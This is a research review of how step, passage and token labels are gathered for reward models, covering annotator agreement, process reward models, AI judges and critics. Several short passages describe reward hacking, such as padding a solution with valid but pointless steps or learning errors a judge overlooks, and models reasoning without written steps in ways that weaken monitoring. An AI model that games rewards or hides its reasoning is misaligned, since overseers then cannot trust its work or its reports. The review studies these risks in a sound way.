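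Agreement on scores was also below 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, in nearly every language and subject. Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with an alpha above 0.90, because many translations had the same obvious fault and there was a clear rule for scoring it. About 60% of them were in standard Arabic instead, and people had instructions to score those zero.

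Smaller units have worked better when someone other than the annotators chose them. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating how faithful summaries of about 200 words were to their sources. One group of annotators rated each summary as a whole. For the second method, the researchers split the same summaries into clauses, and three people judged whether the source supported each clause. The summary's score was the share of supported clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators was lower with clause judgments than with whole-summary ratings, falling from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of short stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of medical papers.

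With this method, annotators don't have to choose where a marked passage begins and ends, and they must judge every clause. But agreement improves partly because errors tend to cancel out in an average. If two people each reject three of 20 clauses, both give the summary 85%, even if they rejected entirely different clauses. Agreement on the overall score is therefore weak evidence that people can identify the faulty parts.

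A second test in the same study provides more direct evidence. The researchers changed names or added negations in 50 clauses and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators judged 92–93% of the clauses correctly, and their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.63 to 0.71. Planted errors are probably easier to judge than the subtler ones that models make. The study also covers only faithfulness to a source, and it is less clear that people could judge clause by clause whether a summary is well organised or leaves out something important.

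Checking every clause is slow. Annotators in the planted-error test took a median of about 41 seconds per clause, or nearly 14 minutes for a summary with 20 of them. Krishna and colleagues looked at whether people could judge only a random half of the clauses. The scores still ranked the summaries in much the same order, but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%.

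## Does labelling the steps of a solution avoid the problem?

Labelling steps avoids part of the problem. An annotator can check whether a line of mathematics follows from the lines before it without knowing how the solution ends, but whether the step is useful still depends on what comes next. Carefully screened annotators have agreed very well on where solutions to school problems first go wrong, though agreement is much lower on hard problems and on solutions that reach the right answer.

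### Valid or useful?

Suppose notebooks cost £3 each, a shop takes £5 off any order above £20, and the question is how much change someone who buys nine notebooks gets from £30. (The answer is £8.) A model writes four steps:

| Step | Does it follow from the text before it? | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nine notebooks cost 9 × £3 = £27. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. £27 is 2,700 pence. | Yes | No |
| 3. The order is above £20, so the price is £27 − £5 = £23. | No, the price is £22 | No |
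| 4. The change is £30 − £23 = £7. | Yes, if step 3 is right | No |

The middle column is about validity. Anyone who can subtract can reject step 3 without reading step 4. The last column is about usefulness. Someone who has read only the first two steps can't be sure that converting to pence is pointless, because the next step might need it. They have to guess what the model will do next, as with any cut-off response.

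Step 4 is awkward to label, because the subtraction is correct but the result is wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked annotators only for the earliest error in each solution.

People may find validity much easier to judge than usefulness, though the most direct comparison involves AI labellers. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers models that search for information before they answer, reports that its AI labeller and a leading model agreed closely on steps that gave an answer (kappa 0.82), but hardly at all on whether a reasoning step added useful new information (0.12). Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that sample.

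### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared labels on steps with labels on final answers. Their annotators saw a school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Annotators have to look ahead to apply the second criterion, but a step that needs correcting counts as a mistake even if a good writer could recover from it.

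All steps before the first major mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers used them to train a process reward model, which scores each step, and compared it with a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. They then used each reward model to help choose among 96 solutions to every test problem.

The step labels made little difference. The chosen answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the process reward model and 14.8% with the other. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% had a mistake in the working with the process reward model and 4.4% with the other.

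One reason is that the reward model trained on final answers had largely learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

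Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on harder problems. They worked at OpenAI and used solutions to competition mathematics from a version of GPT-4. Their instructions defined three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets all those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
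- **Negative:** anything else.

In the notebook example, step 1 is positive, step 2 is neutral and step 3 is negative. Positive steps differ from neutral ones in usefulness, and negative steps differ from neutral ones mostly in validity. But a correct step can also be negative if it is hard to check.

In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point, and the solution continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If all the alternatives were negative, labellers could write their own step. This is close to choosing between continuations of a shared prefix, and it worked poorly. The alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. Only about 5% of the final data came from this phase.

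In the second phase, a model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. This saved time and simplified the comparison with final-answer labels, because the only extra information about a wrong solution was the location of its first mistake. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model, since the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

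Labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers gave them more test questions during the work and removed those whose quality fell too far. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

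The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. If the four notebook steps had probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60, the solution would score 0.057, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. Lightman and colleagues tried four ways of combining the step scores, and the best one counted neutral steps as positive, so its scores didn't depend on whether people thought a valid step was useful.

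When this reward model picked from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was right for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent school examinations and mathematics competitions, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a simple majority vote.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the labels. In a more controlled experiment with smaller models, step labels still performed better at every dataset size. But the large reward model, not people, supplied the labels in that experiment, so it doesn't show how much human inconsistency would reduce the advantage.

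### Do annotators find the same error?

When two people labelled the same solution for Uesato and colleagues, they chose the same first mistake, or agreed there was none, 92% of the time (kappa 0.915). This is far better than the 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors on complete responses. But only 21 of 91 candidates had passed the qualifying test, and the researchers had removed four of those 21 for agreeing with others too rarely, which raises the figure slightly.

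Zheng and colleagues used harder problems and annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. Three experts looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three agreed.

| Problems | First three agreed (solutions with an error) | First three agreed (solutions without an error) | Right-answer solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
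| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (mostly Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The table covers only the 3,400 solutions that the researchers kept. They discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always because no three of the five experts agreed. If the discarded solutions count as disagreements, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of solutions. This is a strict test, because all three had to name the same step. Still, the discarded solutions were probably the hardest to judge, so errors will seem easier to locate to people who use the dataset than they really are.

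The experts also struggled without reference solutions. They didn't have to solve the problems themselves, but they hesitated when unsure of the right approach, which made them slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the solutions. The annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a later dataset of difficult mathematics, also had official solutions. Its quality control included three rounds of review, and the whole process took more than 500 hours.

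Annotators in all four projects had at least the correct final answer. A step can in principle be judged from the preceding text alone, but these agreement figures don't show how well people do this without knowing the correct answer.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A wrong step often doesn't change the final answer. In one of Uesato and colleagues' examples, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, so he is 55 short. The model adds the sales up to 55 instead of 65, and subtracts this from 120 to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracts that from 120, so the two mistakes cancel out and it gets the correct answer, 55.

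Sometimes the mistake is only in the wording. Another solution contains the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but then correctly doubles the daily total.

Solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer are common when problems are hard. Among the Omni-MATH solutions with the right answer, 51.8% contained an error. Some of those errors may be gaps rather than false statements, since Zheng and colleagues also counted missing conditions and justifications. Solutions with thoroughly poor reasoning seem much rarer. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports low reasoning scores for only 66 of 996 solutions with the right answer (6.6%), although it used different problems.

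Annotators often disagree about these errors. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a right-answer solution contained any mistake, but most solutions had none, and kappa was only 0.34. For the system with the lowest published error rate, at least one annotator reported a mistake in 6.8% of solutions, but the two never reported one in the same solution. The published rate of 3.4% is the average of 6.8% and 0%. The comparison between systems is more reliable, because a system trained only on whether its answers were right did worse on both measures. At least one annotator reported a mistake in 31.7% of its solutions, and both did in 7.9%.

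Annotators know there is a mistake to find when the final answer is wrong, but when it is right they have to decide whether a loose phrase or a skipped line is serious enough to count as a mistake. One annotator marked a solution as wrong because it had a blank line before the answer.

### Step labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with completions sampled from the end of each step. A step counted as good if at least one completion reached the right answer. The paper also tried a softer label, the share of completions that reached it.

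These labels measure whether the model can reach a right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. The tidy algebra opening contains a sign error, but the model still reaches a right answer from it 10% of the time. The first rule would label it good in 34% of cases with four completions and in 57% with eight, because each extra completion is another chance to recover from the mistake.

Wang and colleagues found roughly this when they labelled 160 steps of school problems by hand. With four completions from their best model, the rule matched the hand labels 86% of the time. With more completions, the rule became less accurate, while the soft labels moved closer to the hand labels. Reward models trained on the rule's labels and on the soft labels performed about equally well.

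In a more recent check of rollout-based labels for programs that test software, people corrected 46 of 450, or 10.2% (*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026)). They were reviewing existing labels, so they may have left some errors uncorrected, as Riley and colleagues' translators did.

Using the labels to reward each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on school problems. Rewarding only the final answer, with a reward model trained on final-answer labels, raised it to 81.8%.

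It is less clear whether rollout labels are better than human ones. On competition problems, Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues trained on rollout labels, picked right answers more often than a reward model trained on PRM800K. But Wang and colleagues had four times as much data, and their solutions came from models like the ones they were testing, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4. When Zheng and colleagues tested reward models on finding the earliest error, the one they had trained on PRM800K did better than several open ones, including Math-Shepherd.

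The two results would be consistent if rollout labels are better for predicting success and human labels are better for finding mistakes, though the reward models also differed in other ways. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says that automatic step labels can still be worse than labels from people or AI judges.

Rollouts can also measure usefulness, if the label depends on how much a step changes the chance of success. *StepWiser* (2025) tests such labels. Suppose a model solves the notebook problem 90% of the time after step 1, 90% after step 2 and 5% after step 3. Step 2, the conversion to pence, then scores 0, and step 3, the false subtraction, scores −85 points.

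However, a valid step can get a negative score. If a model often fails to check for false solutions after squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x, squaring will lower its chance of success. An annotator who judges validity would accept that step. Both labels are right, but one measures how the step changes the model's chance of success and the other measures whether the step is valid, so a developer who mixes them in one dataset will be training on two different criteria.

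### The decisive error in an agent's record

AI agents carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing code. The record of these actions can be much longer than a mathematical solution. When an agent fails, developers often want to know which step caused the failure.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced in building multi-agent systems read records of failed tasks on which several agents had worked together. Each independently chose the agent mainly responsible and the step where the failure began. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The figure for the step is just below the usual minimum of 0.667. They then discussed the cases until they agreed on a single label for each record, but another group might well have settled on different labels.

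Agreement between annotators depends on the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for the critical step on one set of agent tasks, but 0.67 on a set of software tasks. Both figures overstate agreement because they exclude the records on which no two of the three annotators agreed.

Identifying the decisive error is difficult partly because an annotator has to imagine how the task would have gone without it. Checking whether each step is valid isn't enough, since a sensible search can return a misleading page and an outright mistake may not affect the outcome. *SearchAuditor* (2026) allows for some of this uncertainty by having annotators mark a range of steps around the critical one.

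*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares a person's labels with the agent's measured chance of success from different points in the record. The annotator, who had a background in software engineering, read 30 failed and 10 successful records without knowing which were which. They mostly avoided marking errors in the successful records, but in the failed ones, most of their labels fell where the chance of success had already dropped or wasn't changing. The mistake a reader notices may therefore come after the task was effectively lost. With only one annotator, this result is only suggestive, but it shows the same gap between validity and value that appears in mathematics.

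### Why DeepSeek decided against step rewards

The company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model without a process reward model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the rewards for reasoning tasks came from fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. DeepSeek avoided all trained reward models for these tasks because of reward hacking, where the language model learns to write text that scores well without being better. Retraining a reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power.

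DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project. According to a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of the 500 problems in Lightman and colleagues' test set, with one attempt at each. This shows that a model can become very good at mathematics without step labels. It doesn't show that the labels are useless, because DeepSeek-R1's base model was much stronger than the one Lightman and colleagues used.

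Other researchers have also had DeepSeek's difficulty with defining steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some models broke their solutions into many tiny paragraphs and others into a few long ones, so they had another model redo the paragraph breaks before anyone labelled the solutions. DeepSeek's difficulty with judging steps resembles the experts' hesitation over Olympiad problems.

Reward hacking would remain a risk even if people labelled every step perfectly. If each step that seems valid earns one point, a model could score highly by repeatedly converting £27 to 2,700 pence and back. If the scores are multiplied instead, each extra step tends to lower the overall score, so the model benefits from combining its reasoning into fewer steps. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, so the language model could not adapt to it.

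Zheng and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer also rewards the faulty working behind many right answers. A method called PRIME is meant to provide step rewards without DeepSeek's difficulties. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, PRIME derives these rewards from final-answer labels and keeps updating the reward model on the language model's latest solutions. Nobody has to label the steps, and the reward model has a better chance of keeping up with new ways to exploit it. But the reward model still learns only from whether answers are right, so a faulty solution that reaches the right answer can mislead it.

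The survey describes trained reward models as a supplement to checks on final answers, and identifies the main challenge as getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work. This seems to be the state of published methods in late 2026. Leading companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to know how much they rely on step labels.

### Steps that a program can check

For some mathematics, a computer program can do the annotator's job. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows by fixed rules. This eliminates disagreement between annotators, and the program can check proofs that no available human annotator could follow.

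Lean can check whether a proof step is valid, but not whether it is useful. For example, to prove that some whole number has a square of 9, one can start by proposing the number 2. Lean accepts this step as valid but then requires a proof that 2² = 9, which is impossible. A developer who wants to score unfinished proofs therefore still needs rollouts or some other forecast of whether they will succeed.

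People also have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Most responses, such as advice about a burn, can't be turned into formal proofs.

Formal rules can help with ordinary text indirectly. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) used a program to create chains of reasoning in which each step names the facts and the rule it uses. Some chains contained deliberate errors. Each label depended only on whether the step was valid given the steps before it, and the researchers trained a process reward model on the labelled chains. The labels are exact, though planted errors may be unusually easy to spot.

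### Steps that people can't judge or can't see

Annotators struggle to label solutions that are too hard for them to follow. A reference solution helps, but unsolved problems don't have one. Labelling rules can also penalise the model for an annotator's limits. The instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for many subjects, say to mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. Lightman and colleagues' definition of a neutral step has a similar effect. Such rules encourage reasoning that people can follow, but they also teach the reward model that some correct steps are wrong.

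Models may also write down less of their reasoning, which would leave less to label. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One test measured how hard a problem models could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

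This trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic training improves their ability to predict text.

If a model gives only an answer, developers can ask it to write out a solution afterwards, and annotators can label its steps in the usual way. The labels would show whether the written argument is sound, which is enough for someone who wants a correct proof or a good explanation for a student. They wouldn't necessarily show how the model found the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model's written reasoning may not match what happens inside the network.

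## Can AI systems supply or improve the fine-grained labels?

AI systems can label steps well enough to train useful reward models, at least for mathematics, and they can point out faults that people overlook. But several AI judges can agree on a wrong label, so developers still need human labels or known answers to find out how often the judges are mistaken.

Developers can use AI systems to supply or improve fine-grained labels in three ways. In the notebook problem, the third step contains the error £27 − £5 = £23. An AI judge can replace the annotator and label that step as wrong. An AI critic can highlight the step and leave the decision to a person. If the solution breaks off after "£27 is 2,700 pence", a model can write several endings so that a person judges finished solutions.

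### An AI judge in place of the annotator

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of step labels by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on each. The researchers work on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models.

- **Rollouts:** The researchers labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions with Math-Shepherd's rule, using completions by a Qwen model.
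- **AI judge:** A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the same 860,000 solutions and checked each step.
- **People:** The researchers used about 264,000 samples from PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues' annotators had labelled.

The main test was ProcessBench, in which experts had marked the earliest error, if any, in each solution. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of faulty solutions in which the reward model finds that error and the percentage of correct solutions it accepts. In a separate test, each reward model picked one of eight solutions to a problem, and the researchers checked only the final answer.

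| Source of labels | School problems | Olympiad-level problems | Average of four problem sets | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels had the best average score for finding errors, with less than a third as much training data as the other two. The model trained on the AI judge's labels was too lenient. On the Olympiad-level problems, it accepted 95.4% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 22.3% of the faulty ones. The model trained on rollouts did worse on both, at 54.4% and 12.1%.

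The last column reverses the order, but the differences are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all three. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward model can overlook faulty working behind a right answer without lowering its score on this test.

The comparison doesn't show that people label steps better than an AI judge does. The people and the AI judge labelled different solutions, and the ProcessBench answer key also comes from people. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked the ProcessBench solutions itself, it scored 61.2, more than the reward model trained on human labels. The small reward model trained on the 72B model's labels had evidently not learned everything that model could do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on the same test, and much stronger judges are now available.

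### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining rollouts with the AI judge. They kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition, and a reward model trained on them did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

The filter works because the two methods usually fail for different reasons. A false step passes the rollout check if the model recovers from it, and passes the judge if the judge doesn't notice the mistake. If each method independently mislabels about 30% of solutions, and their labels match one time in five when both are wrong, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 50.8% of solutions, and only 3.5% of those have a wrong label. If both methods always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everything and the filter would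 remove nothing. Qwen models wrote, completed and judged these solutions, so some of their mistakes probably did overlap.

For the final reward models, the researchers started with three million solutions and filtered out half. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. The larger dataset may account for part of the improvement. The filter may also remove many of the hardest problems, because the two methods are more likely to disagree on them.

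More recent methods try to avoid separate step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model directly on an AI judge's probabilities and doesn't need known final answers either. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) has a model reason about a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the final prediction. With just 3,200 labelled solutions, a model with four billion parameters did well on ProcessBench. However, this reward doesn't directly penalise wrong step labels, so a model could label the steps badly and still earn full reward by predicting the outcome correctly.

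### Labels for passages and tokens

AI systems can also mark passages, as CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators did. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, used GPT-4o's marks for preference training:

1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and lists good and poor passages that the critique supports.
2. Each token in a good passage gets +1, each token in a poor one gets −1, and the rest get 0.
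3. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model learns to write similar critiques and marks.
4. PPO uses the Llama model's marks as rewards for individual tokens.

This method did better than PPO with one score per response on summaries, code and general questions. GPT-4o's marks were 93–96% accurate when it reasoned first and marked about 30% of the tokens. Marking 70% didn't help and added noise from style and irrelevant words. This is the trade-off in Li and colleagues' formula, in which finer scores help only if each one is accurate enough.

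The Llama model learned to mark faults in code much better than faults in general answers. For code, it found 71% of the tokens with a negative label, and 84% of the tokens it marked as poor did have one. For general questions, it found only 22% of the negative tokens, and 46% of its marks were correct. Training on these marks would leave most of the poor passages in general answers unpenalised.

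Some faults, such as omissions, have no passage to mark. In one example, GPT-4o criticized a summary for leaving out a character's worry about having a manuscript rejected, but the poor passages it listed were "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training on these marks would make the two phrases less likely without making the model more likely to mention the worry. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring completeness once for the whole answer.

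AI judges disagree about exact boundaries too. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four models mark errors in mathematical solutions and combined the marks to train an error detector. On 500 competition problems, the four models scored between 44 and 71 out of 100 for how closely their marks matched an answer key. In solutions without errors, all four left more than 98% of the text unmarked. The answer key came from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, so the scores only measure agreement with those models.

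*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people at finding translation errors, finding propaganda techniques, and checking text written from data. The models' marks agreed only moderately with people's, but the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less per mark.

### A critic that points out faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early AI critic for annotators that OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review code ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it, so a person gets marked passages to accept or reject.

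OpenAI trained it on planted bugs:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code.
3. A reward model learned from the rankings, and PPO trained the critic to score well.
4. When reviewing new code, the system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for each highlighted passage.

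Planting bugs made the critiques easier to rank. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. A larger bonus in the last step produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

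For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred the critic's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons (95% interval roughly 58–67%). They preferred critiques written by a person with the critic's help to those written by a person alone in 60.4% (roughly 56–65%). The critic also caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

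The critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its comments removed many of them and added new ones less often. Their final critiques were about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer false alarms.

In another test, the critic looked for problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the response with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" responses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only responses in which the critic had reported a problem. And since there were no verified ratings to check against, the critique may have persuaded some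 people to lower a rating that was right.

### More accurate, or only more alike?

McAleese and colleagues also tested accuracy directly by giving contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't detect the bugs either. They used an early version of the critic and only one critique per solution, so a current model might do better.

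Higher agreement among annotators assisted by a critic would not prove that their labels were better. Suppose the critic overlooks the advice to put butter on a burn but objects to the cling film. Without the critic, one annotator might have marked the butter and the other nothing. With it, both might mark only the cling film. They would then agree perfectly, but the most serious fault would be missing from the data. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics can introduce new biases that affect every label in the same way and could harm training.

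Planting errors in responses would show whether an AI critic makes annotators more accurate or only makes them agree more. Annotators would judge these responses, some with the critic's comments and some without, and the comments would include a few deliberate false alarms. Some annotators would probably accept the false alarms, as Riley and colleagues' translators sometimes did.

Human labels may already depend partly on AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) built preference data with human annotators and AI judges. Both received the same guideline, except that the annotators' version included instructions about using language models. If annotators and AI judges rely on similar models, the human labels are a weaker check on the AI ones.

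### Letting a model write the ending

A model could remove most of the guesswork from judging a cut-off response by completing it several times. In the algebra example, the model that wrote the tidy and clumsy openings would complete each one four times. The annotator would mark the eight solutions as right or wrong, and the opening with more right solutions would be labelled better. If the tidy opening led to a right solution 10% of the time and the clumsy one 80% of the time, the clumsy opening would be labelled better in 98% of comparisons, even if the annotator never noticed the sign error in the tidy one.

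Having people judge endings takes much more reading than having them compare openings alone. If each opening has 100 tokens and each ending has 200, comparing two openings means reading 200 tokens without endings and 1,800 with four endings each. Telling apart openings with similar success rates would take far more endings. A program can check answers to algebra problems with far less human effort, so human judgement of endings makes more sense for subjects like medical advice.

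Showing one ending per opening would take less work, but annotators would then be making an ordinary choice between complete responses, and their choice would be used as the label for the openings, as in Rashid and colleagues' method. Annotators could instead see several endings as background and make one overall choice. This requires less labelling, but a single memorable ending might have too much influence.

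As with rollouts, the result depends on which model writes the endings. Even if the developer uses the right model, training changes how it finishes its own openings, so the labels gradually go out of date.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a related method for detecting where a response becomes unsafe. Several language models complete the response from each token, and an AI judge decides whether each completion is safe. In pilot experiments, a threshold of 85% matched human safety labels well. The report notes that a harmless token can lead mostly to unsafe completions, because some models tend to produce harmful text regardless of what came before. The share of unsafe completions therefore depends on the models as well as on the partial response. Because an AI judge read the completions, the results don't show whether people would agree more about cut-off responses if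 they saw some possible endings.

### When AI judges agree with each other

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of six AI judges and three doctoral students on 300 pairs of complete responses. Any two AI judges agreed on 90–96% of the pairs, any two students on 77–80%, and an AI judge and a student on 74–90%. The procedure probably explains part of the AI judges' higher agreement with each other. Each AI preference combined scores on four criteria with the responses shown in both orders, which evens out some noise, whereas each student made a single choice and could call a tie.

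High agreement doesn't establish that the AI judges were right. Two judges who each chose correctly on 97% of pairs could agree on 94% of them, but so could two judges who were each right on only 80%. If the less accurate judges made independent errors, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. To agree on 94%, they would have to be wrong together on 17% of pairs, so each judge would share 17 of every 20 errors with the other. A majority vote among such judges would remove few errors.

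A single model can also repeat its own errors. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a method that flags doubtful passages by checking whether a model makes the same claim each time it answers. When people checked 2,000 passages, 77.7% of the 291 flagged passages were false, but so were 8.6% of those classified as safe. In the passages wrongly classified as safe, the model had made the same false claim in every answer.

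The wording of the question strongly affects AI judges' labels, as it does people's. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 was one of the AI judges whose agreement fell when answers were cut off, but changing the definition of a hallucination affected its agreement even more. When its instructions counted any claim missing from the reference answer as a hallucination, kappa was 0.30 on complete answers and 0.03 on cut-off ones. When they counted only contradictions and false details, kappa rose to 0.79 and 0.56.

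AI judges also differ in how heavily they penalise cut-off responses. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, one judge's average mark for following instructions was 0.17 lower on these responses, while another's was 0.68 lower.

### Checking AI labels with a small human sample

Developers can estimate how often an AI judge is wrong without having people label everything:

1. Take random samples of flagged and unflagged passages, with enough long and cut-off responses to examine separately.
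2. Have at least two people label them without seeing the AI labels.
3. Compare the people with each other, then compare the AI labels with theirs.
4. Re-read the disagreements, along with some of the cases where everyone agreed.

The sample used to check an AI judge needs to include difficult cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and an AI judge did best where they agreed. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Checking the judge only on those items would make it look better than it is.

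In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, the AI judge's labels matched the majority of four annotators on 82.9% of 35 complete responses, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. In nearly all the mismatches, the judge called an answer incorrect when the annotators called it correct. If such a bias is equally strong for two groups of responses, it largely cancels out when researchers compare them. It matters more in training, where the model learns to avoid correct answers that the judge rejects.

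The human labels can be wrong too. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which labels each part of an answer separately, compared a sample of the author's hand labels with an AI judge's. Of 12 disagreements, five were the author's errors, three were the judge's and four were borderline. The author and the judge could both easily tell whether a part of the question had been answered, but had trouble recognising an answer that slightly overstated its source. Re-reading only the disagreements would miss any errors they shared, so the last step of the check includes some agreements.

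Researchers can then use the sample to correct an overall error rate. The method in *SpanUQ* flagged 291 of 2,000 passages (14.6%) as false. About 226 (77.7%) of these were actually false, as were about 147 (8.6%) of the other 1,709. If the sample was random, the true rate of false passages was about 18.7%. This corrects only the overall rate, so a reward model would still learn from the individual wrong labels.

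*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a more direct test, which compares language models trained on the AI judge's rewards with models trained on random rewards or on rewards from an answer key. The paper also says that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, recent Chinese models, used AI judges in training without reporting whether the judges' scores were calibrated. (With calibrated scores, about 80% of the steps that score 0.8 are correct.) Developers also need to repeat the human check during training, because the language model may learn to write the kinds of errors that the judge overlooks.
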